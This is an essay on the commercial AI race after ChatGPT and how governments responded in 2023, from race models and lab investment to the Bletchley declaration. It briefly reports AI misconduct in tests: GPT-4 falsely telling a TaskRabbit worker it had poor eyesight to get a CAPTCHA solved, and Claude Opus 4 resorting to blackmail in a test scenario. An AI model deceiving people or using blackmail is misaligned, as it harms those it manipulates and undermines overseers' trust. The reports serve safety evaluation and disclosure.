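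In the paper's model, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety in equilibrium and the risk of disaster is zero, because cutting safety would improve their chances of winning too little to be worthwhile. If each knows only its own capability, weaker teams compensate by taking risks, and the average risk is about 33%. If both capabilities are public, the average risk is about 42%, because teams that discover they are close cut safety sharply.

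The last step does not hold for every set of numbers. If capabilities run only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be more cautious. The model supports the narrower claim that learning about a race can reduce caution, particularly when the race turns out to be close.

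ChatGPT gave rivals this kind of information. Google and Meta learned how well OpenAI had done with the public, and roughly where they stood themselves. But the model has a single contest with one winner, while several companies can sell chatbots at once and improve them after release. The harm in 2023 was also not shared equally, since Bard's error hurt Alphabet far more than Microsoft. The model fits a later race towards much more capable systems better than it fits the rush to release chatbots.

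More recent theory complicates the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so ignorance can keep them cautious. When firms interact over time, each needs some way to see that the other is also holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about whether danger deters racing. A firm that expects its rival to go ahead faces the same catastrophe whether it moves first or second, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice, and the firms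 race however large it is.

When Pichai was asked on the podcast Hard Fork whether Google would join the six-month pause, Roose suggested that he could stop his own engineers with an email. Pichai asked what that would achieve if others carried on, and said he saw no effective way to pause without governments.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude that month, by which time the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This statement supports the account Dario Amodei gave three years later, though Anthropic published the statement only after ChatGPT had succeeded.

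Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner treated the delay as a costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through, as CSET explains in the study's summary. The price is what makes it credible, since a company that does not mean its promises would be less willing to pay. The authors distinguish four kinds:

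- **Tying hands** means making public commitments that are embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start but can be recovered over time, for example through investment in models that are easier to interpret.

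"Decoding Intentions" classes Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. The paper describes the motive as promoting industry norms rather than winning a larger market share later. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to spur.

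Toner was on OpenAI's board when she wrote the study. Altman confronted her about it and then reportedly tried to have her removed, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which cites The New Yorker. He evidently thought the comparison with Anthropic could damage OpenAI.

Amodei called Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude "very commercially expensive" in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and the company lost the lead in consumer chatbots. Anthropic was small and had limited computing power, so it might have had other reasons not to invite millions of free users, but the delay still hurt its business.

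It is much less clear that the delay worked as a signal of Anthropic's good intentions, because the company did not announce its decision in 2022. If the reporting on ChatGPT's origins is right, a rumour of Claude made OpenAI hurry, so Anthropic's restraint slowed no one else and the model's existence may even have sped up a rival. Google and Microsoft did not wait either once ChatGPT was out.

Amodei makes the more modest claim that "probably the world gained a few months". This is plausible, because the public rush might have started in the summer of 2022 if Anthropic had released Claude then. News of a secret model can still leak, but a rumour among specialists has less effect than a free product with millions of users. Anthropic delayed the race by a few months at most, and the delay could last only until another company decided to launch.

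### How large was the race?

Investment in generative AI start-ups rose almost immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in the field at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell. In 2024 it reached $33.9 billion. The median valuation of generative AI start-ups before new investment rose from $42.5 million in 2022 to $90 million in early 2023, according to PitchBook data reported by Meyer (2023), though the 2023 figure is based on only nine deals.

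Companies then increased their spending on hardware at different speeds. The table gives figures from their accounts in billions of dollars. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. Its financial years end in January of the year after the one shown, and Microsoft's end in June of the year shown.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data-centre revenue | 10.6 | 15.0 | 47.5 | 115.2 | 193.7 |
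| Amazon, capital spending | 61 | 64 | 53 | 83 | 131 |
| Microsoft, capital spending | 21 | 24 | 28 | 45 | 65 |
| Alphabet, capital spending | 25 | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was already growing by about 40% a year before ChatGPT's launch. It then more than tripled in a year, a larger rise than the earlier trend would have produced. The largest quarterly rise came between May and July 2023.

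The three cloud companies' combined capital spending fell slightly in 2023, mainly because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic, then grew by more than half in 2024 and again in 2025. In February 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet between $175 billion and $185 billion. The delay makes sense because a company can reassign engineers in a week but needs years to plan and build data centres. It also makes the later spending harder to credit to ChatGPT alone, since by 2024 companies were responding to better models, paying customers and each other's budgets.

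OpenAI made even larger commitments relative to its size. By late 2025 it had promised to buy or build computing capacity worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while earning roughly $13 billion a year, according to CSET.

ChatGPT's launch did not visibly accelerate growth in the computing power used to train the largest models. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this computing power had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. GPT-4, which was far larger than its predecessors, had finished training before ChatGPT was released. The launch may have helped sustain the growth, since each further step costs much more than the last and investors had to be willing to pay for it.

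Stock markets reacted within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how exposed each listed American company was to generative AI, meaning how much of its work the technology could do or assist with. In those two weeks, shares of the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares of the least exposed. Investors had therefore begun to revise their view of AI's value before Google's code red became public. But exposure concerns companies that might use AI, so the result reflects investors' response to the technology, not to the race among developers.

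*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major model releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially when forecasters took a release as a sign of faster progress. The sample starts with ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether earlier models had the same effect.

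The figures indicate that the race for customers and investment began with ChatGPT's launch, while models had been growing in size since long before it. The fastest change was in how often executives talked about AI. Technology executives mentioned it up to six times as often on earnings calls in early 2023 as in earlier quarters, according to a Reuters analysis carried by RTÉ.

### Did companies test less?

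There is less evidence on testing time, and most of it comes from current and former employees. OpenAI provides the clearest comparison, since it spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, into one week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

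In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

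The company's reply has some merit, because testers could reuse many of the methods they had to invent for GPT-4, and a small update needs less work than a new kind of model. But automation helps most with known dangers and is less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to test for, which were the earlier tester's concern.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts that several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, saying that release schedules were taking priority over safety. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Although he then joined Anthropic, a competitor, he had given up a senior post to make this criticism.

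Some developers also released models without first publishing a system card or model card, the document that usually describes their safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying that the model did not need a card because it was not a frontier model, according to Fortune (2025). Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. It said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. When a card is late, outsiders cannot check the tests before people start using the model, even if the company did run them.

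Openness about safety problems can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, which drew alarmed headlines. Anthropic hopes that such candour will start a "race to the top" on safety. Fortune's reporter thought it could just as easily lead other companies to disclose less.

OpenAI, whose testing before the race is the best documented of any company's, spent much less time on testing once it had several close rivals. Companies had by then made public safety commitments to governments, but these did not set a minimum testing period. The evidence does not show how much testing would have taken place without a race.

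### OpenAI's turn

On 1 December 2025, three years and a day after ChatGPT's release, Altman declared a "code red" of his own to OpenAI's staff. Goldman, citing The Information, reported that he wanted more resources for improving ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, which did very well in tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Google, which in 2023 had been afraid to add Bard to its search engine, added Gemini 3 to search on the first day and so could reach billions of people with it.

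OpenAI still had more users, reporting 800 million a week for ChatGPT while Google had 650 million a month for Gemini. But OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and needed to raise another $100 billion, whereas Google could pay for AI out of its search profits. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from falling behind than Google ever had.

In his memo, Altman promised that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in the company's internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo.

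## How alarm reached governments, March to July 2023

Rival companies reacted to ChatGPT within weeks, but heads of government did not take up the dangers of AI until the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, up from about the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI also published some unsettling details in GPT-4's system card. The Alignment Research Center, an outside safety group, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without help, and found that they could not. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the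 release would affect competition. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would do less to speed up a race, but OpenAI did not wait.

### A call for a pause

Two weeks after the release, more than a thousand people signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. They asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth.

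The signatories set the threshold for the pause at GPT-4 and justified it by citing the race between AI laboratories. WGBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) quotes their complaint that "recent months" had seen laboratories compete to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. They did not mention ChatGPT, but those were the months since its launch. Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, introduced the letter by describing ChatGPT's popularity and the Bing chatbot's misbehaviour. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review might "at some point" be important before it trained future systems, and replied that this point had come.

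No company paused. The letter had gathered more than 30,000 signatures by September, when Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among executives.

Politicians took more notice. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the House of Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, responded with their own letter. They asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on very powerful AI. Britain announced one seven weeks later.

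### May in Washington and Hiroshima

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's risks. Hinton was alarmed by both progress and competition. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he thought Google had been a careful steward until Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing and drew Google into a race. His warning was harder to dismiss than Musk's, because he had given up a post at one of the competitors and was not starting a company.

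Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and Biden dropped in. An official told Reuters that the president had been experimenting with ChatGPT. Harris told the executives that they had a legal and moral duty to make sure their products were safe. The administration announced $140 million for new research institutes, and several developers agreed to let hackers test their models at a convention in August. Meta, which had no popular chatbot, was not at the meeting.

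ChatGPT featured much more openly in the Senate. On 16 May Richard Blumenthal, the chairman of a Judiciary subcommittee, opened a hearing by playing a recording in a clone of his own voice. Software had made the clone from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Sam Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models, set safety standards and require independent audits. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* notes that OpenAI released a free ChatGPT app for the iPhone two days after the hearing.

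The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. Citing the growing prominence of generative AI across countries and industries, they agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would discuss the technology with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI by the end of the year. Its agenda covered copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, and had little to do with extinction. The leaders did not name any company or mention the corporate race. In October the G7 produced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, who were to test advanced systems for risks before and after release, report on their limits and help users recognise AI-generated content.

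In *Governance fix*, Inga Ulnicane counts the Hiroshima process and the later British summit among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI. She criticises both as too narrow because governments concentrated on managing risks and gave the public little say in what the technology should be for.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis. Dario Amodei also signed.

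The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it could be difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The statement did not mention ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the race, and it made no demands. Chief executives who had ignored the call for a pause could therefore sign it while giving up almost nothing. Their signatures were weak evidence that they would slow down, but made it respectable for politicians to talk about extinction.

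### Britain changes course

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, as news of the pause letter was spreading. The government wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, which are large models, including language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks. It warned that doing so might stifle innovation. Existing regulators would instead apply five general principles within their own fields, at first without any new legal duty.

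Ministers already knew the arguments for doing more. They acknowledged in the white paper that no single regulator was likely to cover language models. They considered monitoring the computing power used in training, perhaps by requiring developers to report models above a certain size. They also listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, among the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team would watch. Whitehall therefore did not get the idea of a threat to humanity from the open letters, but it came to treat that threat as more important over the next ten weeks.

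In April, the UK government still put AI safety well behind economic growth. According to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a government press release of 24 April, a new Foundation Model Taskforce would "ensure sovereign capabilities" and make Britain globally competitive. Officials gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of foundation models. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. They promised that the taskforce would also work on safety and reliability, but mainly to win the trust of businesses and the public.

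In a Financial Times essay in April, Hogarth urged a slowdown in the race towards what he called "God-like AI". Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a London summit, told Parliament that the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation".

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed voluntary measures by the laboratories, ways for countries to work together, and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak cited the G7's agreement, reached a few days earlier, that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit, which would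 mean that some of the companies the summit was meant to discuss had helped to suggest it.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before a meeting with Biden in Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited "dozens of leading experts" who had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. It did not mention ChatGPT or GPT-4. It also promoted Britain, stating that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices in London, that the American software company Palantir would put its European headquarters for AI there, and that leaving the European Union let the country act faster. When reporters asked why others would listen to a "mid-sized nation", Sunak replied that Britain was a global leader in AI, according to Verdict (2023).

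The taskforce changed direction eleven days later, when Sunak appointed Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter less than three months before, as its chairman. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research before the summit as a key focus and reported that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models. The taskforce still aimed to build British capability, but Hogarth described its budget as "£100m to spend on AI safety" in a recruitment message quoted in *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year.

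Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to how people described the technology. Using policy analysis that stresses the role of ideas, she finds that the release of well-known generative models produced a sense of crisis. People presented AI as a threat to humanity, and the government changed its approach in response. Cheung sees the ability to define the problem as itself a form of power that can reduce or worsen the harm digital technology does.

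The documents fit her account, moving from growth in April to "existential threats" in May and a safety summit in June. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noticed the same change at the time. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the white paper, it wrote that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March" and mentioned heightened concern about risks to society as a whole. But a study of one country cannot separate the influence of the idea from that of the people promoting it, or from Sunak's wish for an international role after Brexit. Ministers preferred to speak of continuity. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's 2024 response to the consultation, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that she had always wanted a policy both "pro-innovation and pro-safety". Her description is fair on regulation,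 because Britain still passed no law on frontier AI.

### July: the Security Council and the first promises

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July and used it to call the council's first meeting on AI. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired it on 18 July. António Guterres, the secretary-general, explained the urgency by saying that printed books had taken more than 50 years to spread across Europe, whereas ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. The user figure was an uncertain estimate by bank analysts. Guterres supported creating a UN body to govern AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that governments could not leave the technology to companies. The meeting produced no resolution.

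On 21 July Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to

- test models inside and outside the company before release, including for biological and cyber dangers
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
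- let outsiders find and report faults
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their systems could and could not do
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society
- build AI that would help with problems such as disease and climate change.

These promises covered the dangers that worried both Hinton and Google's critics, but they had large gaps. The promises about particular models applied only to future ones more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so no company had to change a product it was already selling. There were also no deadlines, no minimum testing period and no inspector. Most of the promises described things that at least some of the companies were already doing. Their main effect was that other laboratories were expected to match the careful practice of a few, and critics could quote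 the promises when a company fell short. A few days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research.

### How a product became a problem

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some issues and neglect others. He described three mostly separate streams: officials become aware of problems, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anybody wants them, and politics changes with elections, new leaders and the public mood. The three can come together briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window, and people he called policy entrepreneurs then use the chance to attach their proposals to a current problem.

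A focusing event can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters, defined such an event narrowly as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or points to greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same moment. ChatGPT arrived suddenly and everybody learned of it together, but it was a popular product, not a disaster. It better fits Kingdon's looser idea, which includes a policymaker's personal experience. Kingdon also thought that focusing events seldom move an issue by themselves and usually need to reinforce an existing worry.

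Someone therefore had to present ChatGPT's success as a problem. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report on AI crises by the London think tank Chatham House, recommends that officials and experts prepare in advance to frame a crisis in ways that win public understanding and political support. It lists framing among the factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance, because framing affects whether people see an isolated failure or a wider threat. In 2023 the open letters and Hinton's interviews provided that framing. ChatGPT had already made AI familiar and GPT-4 had made its progress look fast, and prominent scientists said that it was dangerous.

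The reasons officials gave fit this division. They mentioned ChatGPT to show what the technology was or how quickly it had spread, as in the Senate, the British taskforce's announcements and Guterres's speech. The pause letter and the American commitments used GPT-4 as a technical boundary. Sunak's officials cited the scientists' warning as their reason for calling a summit. Hardly any government gave the corporate race as its reason, although the pause letter, Hinton and Tegmark all did.

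The other two streams were ready in Britain. The proposal for a summit dated from 2018, and members of the European Parliament had just revived it. Sunak had been in office for only a few months, wanted growth from technology and was looking for a global role. The laboratories' chief executives and the nonprofits behind the open letters acted as policy entrepreneurs.

A weakness of Kingdon's account is that anyone can find three streams behind a decision once a government has taken it. The account is more useful for explaining why the proposal for a verifiable pause failed. Kingdon argued that proposals survive when they look feasible, fit policymakers' values and do not cost too much. A summit, which needed a venue and invitations, met these conditions more easily than a pause. A pause would have needed inspectors that no state had, and governments would have had to hold back an industry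 from which they expected growth.

### What happened to the public debate

The best measurements of press coverage come from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The researchers collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. Two of the researchers then separately classified 400 sentences containing language of danger, half from each period. The table gives a range where their counts differed.

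| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Media attention rose tenfold according to the study's abstract, but a little over sixfold according to the article counts. Articles with language of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mainly because overall coverage grew. Roughly four-fifths of that increase would have happened even if their share of coverage had stayed the same. The share of the language made up of warnings tripled. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this change to specific dangers such as fraud, and part of it to vague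 threats. Articles on artificial general intelligence increased only in line with overall coverage.

The study leaves out sites behind paywalls, including the New York Times, which politicians read. Google may also favour recent articles in its search results, which would exaggerate the rise. Most importantly for the question of cause, the second period runs to 31 May 2023, so it includes GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The study's averages cannot show which of these events contributed most to the change in language, and Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to prove that ChatGPT caused it.

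Opinion polls suggest that ChatGPT did not alarm Americans at once. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By August 2023 it was 52%. Few people had tried ChatGPT by the time of the December poll, so some of the later worry may have come from using it.

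Legislators also talked about AI more after ChatGPT's release. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used automated text analysis and close reading to compare speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion rose steeply in all four, mostly because of ethics and regulation, but their priorities differed. Americans stressed defence, Singaporeans stressed innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. The Swiss said relatively little and concentrated on regulation. ChatGPT reached all four at the same time, so the differences must come from local interests and institutions. They also suggest why governments found it easier to agree to talk than to agree on what to do. However, the study covered speeches rather than policy, and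 it did not include Britain, where policy changed most visibly.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the prevailing stories about AI stayed much the same after ChatGPT's launch, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German internet research institute CAIS. Members still described AI as something that coordinated rules could govern. They were already working on the AI Act, so they could respond to ChatGPT by amending it, and in June 2023 they added duties for general-purpose systems to their version. Britain had no such bill, which left more room for a new initiative.

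### Whom did the alarm serve?

Critics objected to the talk of extinction from the start. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google, and three co-authors responded that it distracted from harms companies were already causing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the public with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee and critic of the industry, asked why developers didn't pause if they thought the technology could be so harmful and were able to stop (cited in Cheung, 2024, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*).

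The companies did have something to gain, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. A licensing system like the one Altman proposed could protect large companies from smaller rivals, and critics cited by Ritchie and colleagues warned that regulating frontier models would centralise power. Altman's conduct added to the suspicion. In May he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark. In June Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk. Musk also had a stake, as he was then setting up xAI. The German broadcaster DW noted that he was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute.

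None of this settles whether the warnings were true. Self-interest also does not explain every warning, since Bengio was a university professor and Hinton had just left his employer. The chief executives would presumably answer Whittaker as Pichai had answered the call for a pause, by saying that stopping alone achieves little if rivals continue. This argument is consistent with sincere concern, but it also gives any company an excuse not to act first. Hendrycks replied to the charge of distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. The center had referred in its preamble to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks."

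Researchers have since tested the charge of distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more in every case. Similarly, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) classified 74 opinion pieces on AI in Swedish newspapers and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14.

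These findings are evidence against the idea that readers can hold only one fear at a time. They are less informative about governments, where money and ministers' attention are scarce. The £100 million that went to Britain's taskforce had been meant for sovereign capability and public procurement, so the turn to safety did not take it from work on discrimination or fraud. But the turn may have drawn attention away from such problems. Sunak's officials did not mention discrimination or copyright when they announced the summit, whereas the G7 leaders, meeting less than three weeks earlier, had put copyright and disinformation on their agenda but not extinction.

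## Bletchley Park and the safety institutes, 2023 to 2024

Rishi Sunak's officials had less than five months to organise the summit he announced in June 2023. They chose Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Formal preparations began only in September, when two of the prime minister's representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, started talks with other countries and the leading AI companies.

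### A narrow agenda and a short guest list

The organisers limited the agenda to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological attack or a cyber-attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that do not act as people intend. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate jobs on a large scale. The government left these harms off the agenda because the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and others were already working on them.

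That was a reasonable division of labour, since no other forum concentrated on the most capable models, but it also suited the companies. Critics argued that talk of the frontier let developers postpone regulation and keep their current products out of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models. He was partly right, since models lose the label as better ones appear, but in November 2023 it still covered GPT-4, an existing model.

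Officials planned for around 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused, and about 150 came. They held four official events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association, so that more people could contribute. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, still wrote to Sunak that the summit was a missed opportunity and that he had marginalised the workers and communities AI would affect most.

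The invitation to China caused a bigger row. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed it in September, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the man denied. Cleverly said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations (HuffPost UK, *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*). Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw the invitation (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but did not know whether Beijing would accept. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. The deputy prime minister confirmed China's acceptance only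 on 26 October, six days before the summit.

### Washington and the G7 publish first

On 30 October, two days before the delegates met, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered safety, discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and American leadership in AI. It contained the only new legal duty on frontier developers to come out of that week. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The rule did not let officials stop a release. No known model had yet reached the threshold. The European Union later set the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

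The G7 published the voluntary code of conduct from its Hiroshima process on the same day. One policymaker familiar with the talks did not expect binding international rules soon, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The policymaker saw the code as a way for like-minded allies to agree on basic terms before bringing in other countries.

British newspapers said that Biden had upstaged Sunak. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, disagreed. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that a smaller country's summit had pushed the superpower to act. The White House had said in July that it was preparing an order, so the summit probably affected the order's date more than its contents.

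### What governments agreed in the declaration

The countries at Bletchley endorsed a joint declaration on the first day. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had an especially strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them, and encouraged companies to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous abilities. The governments themselves planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ between countries.

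The declaration created no legal duties, inspectors, limits on training or international body. It did not mention extinction, although Sunak had cited the scientists' warning about it when he announced the summit. It also did not mention ChatGPT or the race between companies. The closest it came was citing "the acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason why understanding the risks was urgent.

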